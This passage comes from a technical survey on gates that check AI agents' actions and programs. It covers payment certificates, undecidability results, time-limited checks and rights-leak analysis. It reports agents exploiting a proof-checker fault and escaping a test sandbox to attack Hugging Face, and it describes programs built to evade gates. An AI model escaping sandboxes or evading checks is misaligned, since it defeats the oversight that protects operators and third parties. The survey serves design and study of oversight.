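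If a set has a checkable rulebook, a search can confirm that *p* is in the set by listing all finite certificates in order of length and running *V* on each one. Every run of *V* stops, so the search eventually reaches any given certificate. If *p* is in the set, some certificate is valid and the search finds it. If *p* is not in the set, no certificate is valid and the search runs forever.

Conversely, suppose a search procedure *M* confirms exactly the members of a set. The rulebook is the text of *M*, and each certificate is a number *c*. The verifier runs *M* on *p* for *c* steps, so it always stops, and it returns 1 if *M* has confirmed *p* by then. If *M* confirms *p* after *t* steps, then *t* is a valid certificate for *p*. If *M* never confirms *p*, then *p* has no valid certificate.

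The result shows that the search for certificates may never end, even if the checker is total. Each check ends, but there are infinitely many possible certificates, and however many have failed, the next one might be valid.

The search for a certificate is guaranteed to end only if forbidden programs have certificates too. If one checkable rulebook covers all the permitted programs and another covers all the forbidden ones, the search can alternate between the two kinds of certificate until it finds a valid one. Pérez-Acle proves that such a pair of rulebooks exists exactly when the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, at least one of the two groups must lack a complete set of certificates, so some permitted programs may have none.

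A gate can be total if it leaves the search for a certificate to the proposer and checks only the certificate it receives. If the certificate fails the check, the gate can truthfully report that the certificate is invalid, but not that the action breaks the policy, because the proposer might have missed a valid one.

A checker that always stops can still be slow. If someone submits "ten billion" as the certificate that a program opens the safe, the verifier has to run up to ten billion steps. A practical gate therefore limits the length of certificates and the time it spends on each, which makes it less complete because it rejects some valid certificates.

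### Binding a certificate to one action

Alice's signed request contains only the instruction to read foo, so its proof would still be valid if someone copied both and sent them to Bob again. This does little harm when the action is reading a file, but a reusable certificate for a payment would let the assistant make the same payment repeatedly.

A certificate for a payment should therefore apply to one exact payment, to the state of the records when someone checked it, and to a limited time. Suppose the payment assistant's policy has two conditions. Payments to each recipient may total at most 500 a day, and the user must approve every payment. On Monday, Maple Plumbing has already received 450, and the assistant proposes to pay it another 50. It submits this certificate, whose details are illustrative:

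| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay 50 to Maple Plumbing, payment number 1047 |
| State | Version 312 of Monday's record of payments to Maple |
| Expiry | Monday, 14:05 |
| Approval | The user's signature on the action and the expiry time |

The gate receives the proposal at 14:02 and checks it as follows:

1. It compares the recipient, amount and payment number in the certificate with those in the proposed payment. They match.
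2. It verifies that the user's signature covers this action and this expiry time.
3. It looks for 1047 in its list of used payment numbers and does not find it.
4. It reads the trusted clock. The time is before 14:05.
5. It reads the current version number of Maple's record, which is still 312.
6. It takes the total of 450 from that record and adds 50. The result is 500, which is within the cap.
7. It marks 1047 as used, adds the payment to the record as version 313, and sends the money.

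Nothing else may change the record between steps 5 and 7. The gate takes the total from its own record because a total supplied by the assistant could be wrong. The kernel computes the proof obligation itself for the same reason.

Each part of the certificate prevents a different error:

| What happens | Step that fails |
|---|---|
| The assistant proposes 60 with a certificate for 50 | 1 |
| The assistant also changes the amount in the certificate to 60 | 2 |
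| The assistant submits the certificate again after the payment | 3 |
| The proposal arrives at 14:06 | 4 |
| Another program pays Maple 20 at 14:01 | 5 |

In the last case, paying another 50 would bring the total to 520. Step 6 would also detect this, since the gate reads the current total. The version number is essential when the gate relies on an earlier check that it doesn't repeat, such as a person's review of Maple's invoices.

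Binding a certificate to too much of the state causes false blocks. If the version number covered all the assistant's payments, a payment to Oak would invalidate the certificate for Maple, even though Maple's total would still be 450. The state in the certificate should include everything the conditions depend on and as little else as possible.

The gate in this example could check the cap without a certificate. Only the approval has to come from outside the gate, and it is a record of a person's action rather than a proof.

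### Records of approvals and receipts

A proof lets a checker derive a conclusion from stated assumptions. A receipt reports that something happened, such as "the user approved payment 1047" or "the bank tool sent 50". A checker can test a receipt's signature and compare it with other records, but cannot derive the event from the receipt. Proof-carrying authorization uses both. Charlie's signed statement is a receipt for what he certified, and the proof shows that this statement and the others are enough to grant access.

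*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a company preprint, describes certificates that consist mainly of records. The system is for organisations whose agents run on several platforms, where the same action may appear as a typed command on one and a tool call on another. Each certificate describes the action in a common format, including where data will go and whose account the agent will use. It also contains receipts from the platform, records of human approvals, material for replaying the decision, and a digest. The digest is a short fingerprint computed from the record, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the record.

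The system fills in the certificate over five stages. It decides whether the action may proceed, opens a record, stores the assumptions behind the decision, waits for approval if the policy requires it, and records the outcome. If someone later replays the decision, the system recomputes the description of the action, the risk result, the policy version and the digest, and reports missing evidence or differences from the stored record.

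A valid certificate of this kind shows that the record is complete enough to replay and that the replay agrees with what the system stored. Despite its name, it does not prove that the action complied with the policy. Like Alglave and Cousot's guarantee, it depends on faithful records of what the agent did. It also depends on the approval system identifying the approver correctly.

Some of these certificates also come too late for a gate to use. Wang classifies approvals by whether anyone could enforce them. On some platforms the system can stop an action until a person approves it, but on others it receives the evidence only after the action has taken effect. The certificate records which case applies, so a reader can tell whether the approval could have blocked the action.

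Wang tested the system on 96 recorded actions, made by replaying 24 scenarios on four kinds of platform. The system chose the intended response, such as allowing an action or asking for approval, in every case. A set of fixed rules did so in 58.3% of cases and a simple risk score in 37.5%. Some of the platforms provide little evidence, so receipt completeness was 0.516, where 1 means every expected receipt was present.

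These results are weak evidence for how well the system would work elsewhere, because the scenarios and exact thresholds are not public, the benchmark comes from the system's developers, and the 96 cases are variants of only 24. However, when Wang removed the part that protects the integrity of records, every decision remained correct, but no record had a stable digest. Decision quality and record integrity are therefore separate properties, and an intact certificate can record a bad decision.

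### Certificates that an agent assembles

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model assembles a certificate piece by piece while ordinary software controls what goes into it. The system is for agents that answer questions about code, such as whether a proposed change will pass its tests. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's tools and receives its answers.

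The certificate is a form with a fixed set of questions. The model proposes entries, and the harness admits or refuses each one, never deletes an admitted entry, and grades the evidence for each question:

| Grade | What the harness has checked |
|---|---|
| Open | There is no usable entry |
| Filled | The model has written an answer |
| Cited | The answer refers to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | The harness ran the program and observed the event |

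The model can propose a final verdict at any time, but the harness accepts it only if the answers have the required grades and do not contradict the verdict. For example, if the model writes that it has reproduced a crash, the entry can be graded no higher than "cited" until the harness reproduces the crash itself.

Anyone with the same code and entries can recheck the verdict without running the model. The order of the entries should not matter, because the final check depends only on which entries the certificate contains. He and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of real certificates 25 times each, and the harness reached the same decision every time.

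The grade of a valid certificate determines what it establishes. A "witnessed" certificate establishes that the fault occurred when the harness ran the program, provided that the harness, the task definition, the software that runs the program, and the test that recognises the fault can all be trusted. He and colleagues checked that test on 142 pairs of programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. The harness confirmed a crash in every faulty version and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent submitted supposed reproductions for 138 of the repaired versions.

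He and colleagues also wrote fake crash reports by hand and found two that the crash test alone would have accepted. No agent produced one in the experiments. The absence of false acceptances therefore reflects how these agents behaved and does not show that the harness would resist an agent trying to deceive it.

The system confirmed 293 of 475 warnings about one common kind of crash in real projects, compared with 253 for an agent that had the same model and ordinary command-line access. The 182 warnings the system did not confirm may be false alarms or real faults that it failed to trigger. Runs without a crash cannot distinguish between the two, so the system reports only that it found no witness within its budget.

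Certificates are much weaker at the "cited" grade, because the harness checks that the cited line exists but not that it supports the model's claim. He and colleagues measured the effect by asking agents to predict, without running any code, whether proposed changes would pass their tests. Half of the changes in each of two test sets passed. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, counting a missing verdict as wrong, for the strongest of the four models tested and one of the weaker ones.

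| Model | Test set | Agent alone | With certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | DeepSWE | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench-Live | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5 | DeepSWE | 48.5% | 50.7% |

The figures for the agent alone come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even with the stronger model, about three in ten verdicts were wrong or missing when the harness required a certificate. With GLM-5 on the harder test set, the system did about as well as always giving the same answer. The harness applied its rules to every verdict it accepted, but those rules did not test whether the model understood the code.

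## Gates that judge programs before they run

An agent sometimes proposes a program as its action. The payment assistant, for example, might write a script that reads a month of invoices and pays the ones that are due, instead of proposing one payment at a time. If the gate has to accept or reject the whole script before it starts, it must account for everything the script could do.

### From halting to forbidden payments

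Suppose the gate must refuse every script that would ever pay someone 600, which breaks the daily cap, and accept every other script. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write this script:

1. Run *M* on *w* without letting it make any payments.
2. Pay Maple Plumbing 600.

The script makes the forbidden payment exactly when *M* halts on *w*. A gate that gave the correct verdict on every script of this form would decide halting, which no procedure can do. So no gate for this rule can be accept-sound, complete and total at once, even if it can read the whole script and has no time limit.

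In a 2021 article on whether a superintelligent machine could be contained, Alfonseca and colleagues reduced the halting problem to the question of whether a machine will harm people. Pérez-Acle credits them with this construction.

The computation in line 1 can be short and easy to read. For example, a script could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and pay 600 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Computer searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The script is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a proof that the script is safe would also prove the conjecture.

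### Rice's theorem

The same argument applies to many other rules. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it does.

To prove this, suppose first that a program that runs forever and computes nothing lacks the property, and let *q* be a program that has it. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *M* on *w* and then does whatever *q* does. If *M* halts on *w*, the new program computes the same thing as *q*, so it has the property. If *M* never halts, the new program computes nothing, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property would therefore decide whether *M* halts on *w*. If the program that runs forever has the property instead, the same argument works with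 a *q* that lacks it.

Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return, but a script can make a forbidden payment and never return anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore proves a version for the sequence of actions a program performs. The proof still works because the constructed program performs no actions while *M* is running.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains a payment command. A gate can easily decide this. If it accepts only scripts without a payment command, it is accept-sound for the cap but incomplete, because it rejects every script that pays a bill.

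### What evidence can confirm about three rules

Even if no gate can always answer correctly, it might still be possible to confirm every violation, or every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle examines this for three rules, each on its own:

- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must publish the same sequence of values in both cases. Timing does not matter, and an observer cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped.
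- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every request.

| Rule | Can a search confirm every violation? | Can a search confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | no |
| Confidentiality | no | no |
| Response | no | no |

We can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs the forbidden operation. The two-line script above complies exactly when *M* never halts, and no search can confirm this for every *M* that never halts, so we cannot always confirm compliance.

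The other four negative answers have similar proofs. Each program in the next table belongs to the category in its row exactly when *M* never halts.

| Category | Program | If *M* never halts | If *M* halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the secret | Run *M*, then publish the secret bit | publishes nothing for either bit | reveals the bit |
| Leaks the secret | If the bit is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run *M* and then publish 0 | publishes 0 for one bit and nothing for the other | publishes 0 for both bits |
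| Answers every request | On request *n*, run *M* for *n* steps. Loop forever if it has halted, otherwise answer | answers every request | fails on all later requests |
| Leaves a request unanswered | Run *M*, then answer | answers nothing | answers every request |

Of the six groups of programs that these rules define, only the unsafe programs have a checkable rulebook, because only confirmable sets have one.

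Confidentiality and response are harder than safety in another sense. A device that decided halting could also decide safety, by checking whether a search for a violation would ever halt. Pérez-Acle proves that the same device would not be enough to decide confidentiality or response. Response, for example, involves a separate unlimited wait for each of infinitely many requests.

### Which rules a finite record can settle

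Pérez-Acle also gives a general test for rules about visible behaviour, which here means the forbidden operations a program performs, the values it publishes and the answers it returns. A finite record lists the events that a program must show first on finitely many inputs. A program matches the record if its behaviour on each of those inputs begins with the listed events. A search can confirm every member of a category exactly when some procedure can list a collection of finite records such that

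a program is in the category ⇔ it matches at least one record in the collection.

For unsafe programs, the collection contains every finite sequence of events that includes the forbidden operation.

If such a collection exists, the search runs the program on the inputs in each record, alternating between records, and stops when the program matches one. The converse is harder to prove. A category can lack such a collection for either of two reasons, and Pérez-Acle shows that in both cases a search for its members would also confirm that programs never halt.

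One reason is that a program can leave the category by doing more. A script that has made no payments complies with the cap, but stops complying if it then pays 600. In general, suppose *p* is in the category, and *q* does everything *p* does and then something more that takes it out. We can write a program that behaves like *p* while it runs *M* in the background, and continues like *q* if *M* halts. This program is in the category exactly when *M* never halts.

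The other reason is that no finite part of a program's behaviour is enough to put it in the category. For example, a program that answers a thousand requests may not answer every request. Here we write a program that runs *M* and behaves like *p*, but goes silent once *M* halts. On input *n*, it runs *M* for at least *n* steps before doing anything visible. If *M* halts, the program therefore does something visible on only finitely many inputs, and only a finite amount on each. This is not enough, so again the program is in the category exactly when *M* never halts.

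This result gives a quick check for any rule that permits some programs and forbids others. The rule must either permit or forbid the program that never does anything visible. No search can confirm every program on the same side as this silent program, because a program that has been silent so far may later do something that puts it on the other side.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to define compliance by something the program does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A search can confirm compliance with such a rule, but the rule guarantees much less than a prohibition. A script that publishes its planned total and then pays 600 still complies with a rule that requires only the statement.

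### A safe program that the rulebook misses

A gate might accept only programs that come with a valid safety certificate. If the rulebook behind the certificates is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe program, we can use its verifier to write a safe program that it fails to certify. Call this program *q*:

1. Go through all possible certificates, looking for one that the verifier accepts for *q*.
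2. If there is one, make the forbidden payment.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own text in this way. If *q* had a valid certificate, it would find the certificate and make the payment, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Since the rulebook is sound, *q* has no valid certificate. It searches forever and never pays, so it is safe.

The program *q* consists of the verifier and a fixed amount of extra code, so a verifier of *n* bits misses a safe program of *n* bits plus a constant. Adding *q* to the verifier as a special case creates a new verifier, which misses another safe program. Every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs, because if one missed only finitely many, we could add them all as a list and get a sound verifier that confirms every safe program, which is impossible.

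Refusing *q* does no harm, because *q* does nothing useful. But a program could run the same search in the background while paying bills correctly, and the rulebook would fail to accept that program too.

Pérez-Acle built a *q* for each of four simple certifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. No certifier certified its *q*, and no *q* performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. The extra code took about 940 characters, so each *q* was between 3 and 16 times as long as its certifier. "About *n* bits" is accurate only when the certifier is much longer than the extra code.

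Pérez-Acle claims similar results for both sides of confidentiality and response, but the printed proof for programs that answer every request contains a mistake. On each request, the constructed program searches through all certificates and answers only if it finds no valid one. There are infinitely many certificates, so if none is valid, the search never ends and the program never answers. The proof works if the program checks only the first *n* certificates on request *n*. If a valid certificate existed, the program would eventually find it and stop answering, so the rulebook would have certified a program that breaks the rule. Since the rulebook is sound, there is no valid certificate, and the program answers every request.

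### What a time limit changes

Real systems usually stop a script after a fixed time. If the rule covers only what a program does in its first *T* steps, compliance is decidable, because the gate can run the program for *T* steps in isolation and see what happens. A faster gate would have to work out the answer from the program's text.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gate can do this for every program. For any gate that always answers, we can write a program *d* that does the following:

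1. Run the gate's code on *d* with the limit *T*.
2. If the verdict is "accept", make the forbidden payment. If it is "refuse", stop.

If *d* gets the verdict with enough time left to act on it, the verdict is wrong. A gate that is always correct must therefore take so long that *d* cannot finish within *T* steps. On a machine that can run a copy of another program with little overhead, the gate therefore needs about *T* steps, up to a constant factor.

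The program *d* is short because it contains only the gate's code, a few instructions and the number *T*. A limit of one million takes 20 bits to write, and doubling it adds one more. The checking time therefore depends on how long the program may run, even when its text is short.

In the worst case, a check that is right about every program takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. A faster check must sometimes be wrong or give no verdict.

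Every real computer has finite memory, which also makes the question decidable in principle. A program that uses *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* configurations. If it runs for 2^*m* steps without a violation, it has repeated a configuration and will keep repeating the same steps. But for some programs, an always-correct gate would need on the order of 2^*m* steps. For *m* = 100, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The gate would also need roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

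Pérez-Acle tested the construction on eight simple gates, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. For each gate and limit, a generator wrote a program like *d* from the gate's code. The gate that ran the program for all *T* steps was right at all eight limits and on 40 ordinary test cases, at a cost of *T* + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong about their programs at every limit:

- two ran the program for fewer steps, *T*/2 and √*T*;
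- one searched the text for the forbidden operation, and one judged the program by its length;
- one always accepted, one always refused, and one tossed a coin.

The coin presumably did no better because the experiments used fixed random seeds, so a program could reproduce the toss. An attacker also needs a copy of the gate's code to build *d* this way, although *d* exists even if the attacker has no copy.

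### Gates that need not classify every program

A gate can still be useful if it refuses some harmless programs, as long as it accepts the ones that people need. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the set *O* of programs that the gate must accept from the larger set *P* of all permitted programs. A gate meets its obligations and accepts nothing forbidden if the set *A* of programs it accepts satisfies

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

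We call a set *A* with this property a separator. A total gate of this kind exists exactly when there is a decidable separator, because a total gate decides the set it accepts, and a procedure that decides a separator can serve as the gate. If the gate may leave some programs waiting forever, the separator need only be confirmable.

When *O* equals *P*, the only separator is *P* itself, and the theorem reduces to Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's earlier result about static analysis.

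For the payment assistant, the company might promise to accept every script that is a plain list of payments with fixed recipients and amounts, as long as the totals stay within the cap. The gate checks the format and adds up the amounts. The table assumes that neither recipient has received anything yet that day.

| Script | Must the gate accept it? | Is it permitted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
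| Pay Maple 200 and Oak 300 | yes | yes | accept |
| Pay Maple 200, then pay Maple 400 | no | no | refuse |
| Repeat ten times: pay Maple 50 | no | yes | refuse |
| Search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, then pay 600 | no | unknown | refuse |

The third script contains a loop, so it is not a plain list. The gate could accept it under a larger separator that allows loops with a fixed number of repetitions. For the last script, "not a plain list" is a true reason for refusing, but "exceeds the cap" might be false.

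A separator doesn't always exist. Suppose users mark each script as urgent or optional, and the company promises to accept every permitted script marked urgent. Infinitely many permitted requests are then optional, but this doesn't help, because any permitted script might be marked urgent. It also isn't enough that a program can list all the scripts in *O*, because the gate has to decide whether a script is in *O*, and some sets that a program can list are undecidable.

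Simple separators can also refuse many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this in small models with a fixed number of states, where graph algorithms can classify every case exactly. There are 2,744 models with three states and 5,153,632 with five. A gate that accepted only models with no forbidden operation anywhere let through 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state models. For confidentiality, a gate that accepted only models that publish nothing let through 35.3% of the compliant three-state models and 10.9% of the compliant five-state models. For response, a simple test for cycles was exact.

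The crude tests cause the losses in these models, since an exact test was available. Larger finite systems may have too many states to classify exactly, in which case a designer has to look for a separator that people can work with. Kernel verifiers, which check small programs before an operating system loads them, take this approach.

### Are the hard programs only contrived ones?

These theorems might not matter in practice, because a program that runs the gate's code and then does the opposite looks nothing like an ordinary script. Pérez-Acle therefore measured how often a simple time-limited test fails on programs not designed to defeat it.

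The main experiment used 2.2 million random programs for a very simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and accepted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then. The table gives the errors for unsafe programs.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
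| 8 | from 0% of the shortest to 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | none |

Even the worst figure, 30.2% of unsafe programs, is about half a percent of all random programs of that length. Most unsafe programs performed the forbidden operation almost immediately, with a median of 2 to 6 steps depending on program length.

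Short programs were even easier to judge. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that used two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program performed the forbidden operation by step 6, so an eight-step test made no errors. Methods that gave only verdicts based on a proof certified 98.2% of these programs as safe and were never wrong.

The confidentiality test ran a program for a fixed number of steps with each value of the secret bit and compared what it published. At 64 steps, the test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and raising the limit to as many as 4,096 steps did not change these rates. The 5,434 programs wrongly refused at 4,096 steps all published the same endless sequence for both values of the bit but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead of the other when the test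 stopped.

The test could instead compare only the part of the sequence that both runs had already published. That would prevent these false blocks, but the test would then accept a program that publishes 0 for one bit and nothing for the other.

The results suggest that hard cases are rare among random programs, but real agents might write very different ones. A script that processes invoices may run for millions of steps before its first payment, so a 128-step test would stop too early to check that payment. The error rates also exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify, which may include some of the hardest. None of the random programs was written to evade the test. An attacker could defeat a 128-step limit with a program that counts down from 63 before acting, which in one of Pérez-Acle's templates delays the forbidden operation to step 129. The Goldbach script passed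 tests of up to a million steps.

Low average error rates are consistent with the theorems. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed probability distribution over a language model's outputs, there is a gate that accepts nothing forbidden and has an arbitrarily small probability of refusing a permitted output. The gate stores a finite list of the permitted outputs among the most likely ones and refuses everything else. The proof shows that the list exists, but for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce such lists in general.

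A gate's low average error rate is less reassuring when an adversary chooses the output. Suppose one use in a thousand is an attack, a tenth of attacks get a forbidden output past the gate, and each successful attack causes a loss of at least 10,000. The expected loss is then at least 1 per use, however rarely the gate makes mistakes in ordinary use.

### Checking actions instead of programs

A gate that checks each payment as the script requests it avoids most of these problems because, like Schneider's monitors, it does not have to predict what the script will do.

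Rice's theorem implies that a monitor that has to predict an arbitrary program's next action from the program's text cannot determine in general whether that action will violate a policy. The theorem does not imply this for a gate that receives the action before it takes effect. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), a company preprint, overlooks this distinction and applies the limit to all runtime monitors, unless someone restricts the programs they monitor.

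Amer and colleagues prove a result much like Ray's theorem for monitors that can stop a running program. If the policy forbids certain actions by name and complete mediation holds, an exact monitor only has to compare each proposed action with a list.

McCann's own proposal relies on the same fact. Programs may compute anything, but they can affect the world only by issuing structured requests, which a gate then checks. McCann argues that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to these checks because a request is data, not a program, and concludes that the request's properties are decidable "by construction".

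A payment request with a recipient and an amount is structured data, but structured data can also contain a program. The request "run this script" has a simple format, and a gate can easily check whether the assistant is allowed to make requests of that kind. If the gate must also determine what the script would do, it faces an undecidable problem. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any policy about delivered text, if no procedure can decide which texts are forbidden, no monitor can decide exactly which deliveries to stop. But if a computer runs the delivered text, a second gate that checks each of the computer's actions can still stop the forbidden ones.

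McCann also argues that no content filter can determine whether an arbitrary output violates a rule about its meaning. Rice's theorem doesn't establish this either, because a filter examines one piece of text, not everything a program might produce. McCann acknowledges this and gives another reason, which is that people cannot state precisely what counts as harmful or private. That is a problem with specifying the policy, and it would remain even if every precise question about programs were decidable.

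### Agents that call tools

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the halting argument to an agent that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs. The agent asks the computer to run a harmless program and, if that program returns a result, asks it to run a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will ever make the dangerous request, we would have to decide whether the harmless program halts.

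This is a limit on prediction. A gate between the agent and the computer doesn't need to predict anything here, because it can refuse the dangerous request when the agent makes it. The paper's separate result about gates is that none can block exactly the programs that compute the same function as a given dangerous program, which follows directly from Rice's theorem.

The paper's definition of danger also leaves out rules such as the payment cap. Under this definition, whether a request is dangerous depends only on the program it runs, not on the input. A payment tool would therefore have to be dangerous for every amount or for none, but the cap permits a payment of 50 and forbids one of 600. The theorems therefore don't fully support the claim in the paper's title.

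The paper's result about lists of approved tools is more useful to designers. If an approved tool is an interpreter, which runs any program it receives as data, an agent can run a dangerous program without naming an unapproved tool. The gate must therefore check the data or control what the interpreter can do to the outside world.

Franco and Gershenson extend this argument to people who act on what a chatbot tells them, and conclude that nobody can verify whether its messages are safe. Amer and colleagues show that such a proof would require the recipient to carry out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person does this, so the argument does not establish a theorem about persuasion.

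Franco and Gershenson also consider agents with limits on the number of entries in their context, the size of each entry, and the running time of their tools. If a procedure can also decide which programs are dangerous, it is decidable whether a given agent will ever request one. Removing any of the three limits makes the question undecidable again.

The decidable version is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A verifier that could only observe how the agent responds to each context might have to try almost every context. For a context of ten entries, each a single digit, that could take just over ten billion observations.

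These drawbacks also come from predicting a whole run. Assuming a procedure that recognises dangerous programs makes the prediction decidable, but it also lets a gate check each request as it arrives.

### Better search and individual proofs

Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the limit remains even if a language model is much better than older methods at finding inputs that make a program misbehave. They consider a loop in which a model proposes inputs and a reliable test runs the program on each one. If the test finds no violation within a number of attempts that can be computed in advance, the loop stops and reports that there is none.

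The loop is right whenever it reports a violation, but if safety is undecidable, it must also declare infinitely many unsafe programs safe. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could correct it with a list of exceptions, and the corrected loop would decide safety. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A better model finds more violations in the same number of attempts, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that the program is safe.

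Kang and Kim also point out that people can still prove particular programs safe, as with the train, but that the proof checker may be faulty. They cite Lean, a widely used proof checker, whose developers recently fixed three faults found by adversarial testing with AI. An agent had used one of the faults to derive a contradiction.

A sandbox needs no proof about the program, but it does require complete mediation. Kang and Kim discuss a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. They got out through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The sandbox had passed its tests, but they had not covered the combination of faults the agents used.

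### Letting a script see its own verdict

The programs that defeat gates in Pérez-Acle's proofs contain or simulate the gate's code. A designer might try to prevent this by using a script language too simple to simulate the gate. *The gate of self-address* (Sifnaios, 2026), a mathematical preprint that is not about AI, shows how one extra command can bring the problem back.

Suppose scripts can only list payments, and the designer adds a command that returns the gate's verdict on the script containing it. Someone submits the script "if the verdict is accept, pay 600; otherwise do nothing". If the gate accepts the script, it exceeds the cap. If the gate refuses it, the script does nothing, so the refusal is a false block. No total gate can therefore be exact for the extended language, even though the original language was easy to check.

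Sifnaios also considers computing the verdict in rounds, each using the previous round's verdict. Every round is computable, but for a script like this one the verdict alternates between "accept" and "refuse" forever. A gate can stay accept-sound and total by refusing every script that uses the command, but to keep the language exactly checkable, the designer has to leave the command out.

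## Policy languages whose questions can be decided

Omitting a feature from a policy language can keep its policies checkable, just as omitting one command from a script language can keep its scripts checkable. How much a designer must omit depends on whether people will only evaluate their policies or also analyse them. Evaluating a policy means deciding whether it permits a given action now. Analysing it means answering a question about everything it permits, such as whether it can ever refuse an action, whether someone can ever gain a certain right, or whether two versions of it agree.

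A gate only has to evaluate its policy, but the people who write the policy need analysis to find their mistakes. For example, a rule might refuse a payment when the recipient's earlier payments that day total more than 500 and the number of earlier payments is 0. These conditions can't both hold, so the rule never refuses anything, and a gate could evaluate it correctly for years without anyone noticing the mistake.

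*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a preprint about a gate for agents that run shell commands, separates evaluating a policy from proving what it guarantees. A policy in Tether's language can refer only to policies declared before it, so the references never form a loop and evaluation always ends. But to establish that an agent can never use the network after reading a sensitive file, the policy's author needs a proof that covers action sequences of any length.

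### Whether a right can ever leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed how much the two tasks can differ. They studied a table of rights like Anderson's, calling the rows subjects and the columns objects. Every subject also has a column, so subjects can have rights to each other and to themselves.

Commands change the table. Each command can check that certain rights are present, and then carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets Sam give Joe the right to read a file if Sam owns the file.

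One lookup in the table shows whether Joe may read the file now. Before sharing the file, Sam may also want to know whether the right to read it could later spread to someone he doesn't trust, that is, whether any sequence of commands can put the right into a cell that lacked it at the start. Sam could give the right to anyone himself, so the table used for this check should leave out Sam and anyone else he trusts not to pass the right on.

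No procedure can answer this question for every system. The proof shows that a table and its commands can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which state it enters next, and whether the head moves left or right. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever enters its final state, which is a form of the halting problem.

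| Part of the machine | What represents it in the table |
|---|---|
| A tape cell | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject owns the next one |
| Symbol *X* in a cell | The cell's subject has the right *X* to itself |
| State *q*, with the head at a cell | The cell's subject has the right *q* to itself |
| The last cell used so far | Its subject has the right "end" to itself |

Suppose when the machine reads *X* in state *q*, it writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command takes two subjects, *s* and *s*′. It checks that *s* owns *s*′ and that *s*′ has the rights *q* and *X* to itself. If so, it removes those two rights, gives *s*′ the right *Y* to itself, and gives *s* the right *p* to itself. Moves to the right work similarly, but when the head passes the last cell used so far, the command also creates a subject for the next cell.

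At most one command's conditions hold at any moment, so the table can only follow the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine enters that state. A procedure that decided whether rights can leak would therefore decide whether the machine ever reaches that state.

The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command then can't both create a subject and link it to the tape. New subjects start without rights, and commands can distinguish subjects only by their rights, so creating more than one is pointless. Removing rights doesn't help, because no command requires a right to be absent. The remaining operations add rights to a table of limited size, so a program can try every useful sequence. With three kinds of right, 10 users and 20 files, any possible leak can be set up in at most 1,024 commands.

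Harrison and colleagues' formal definition of a leak also counts a right that someone loses and then regains. Tripunitara and Li (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, 2006) pointed out that the original proof misses this case, in which removing a right does matter. They corrected the proof, and the question is still decidable.

Limiting each command to one operation is too strict for most real systems, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two. Forbidding creation also makes the question decidable, because the table can't grow, but it is then PSPACE-complete. Narrower systems can be much easier to analyse. According to the *Foundational Results* chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security a program can decide in time proportional to its size.

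### Whether a policy ever refuses anything

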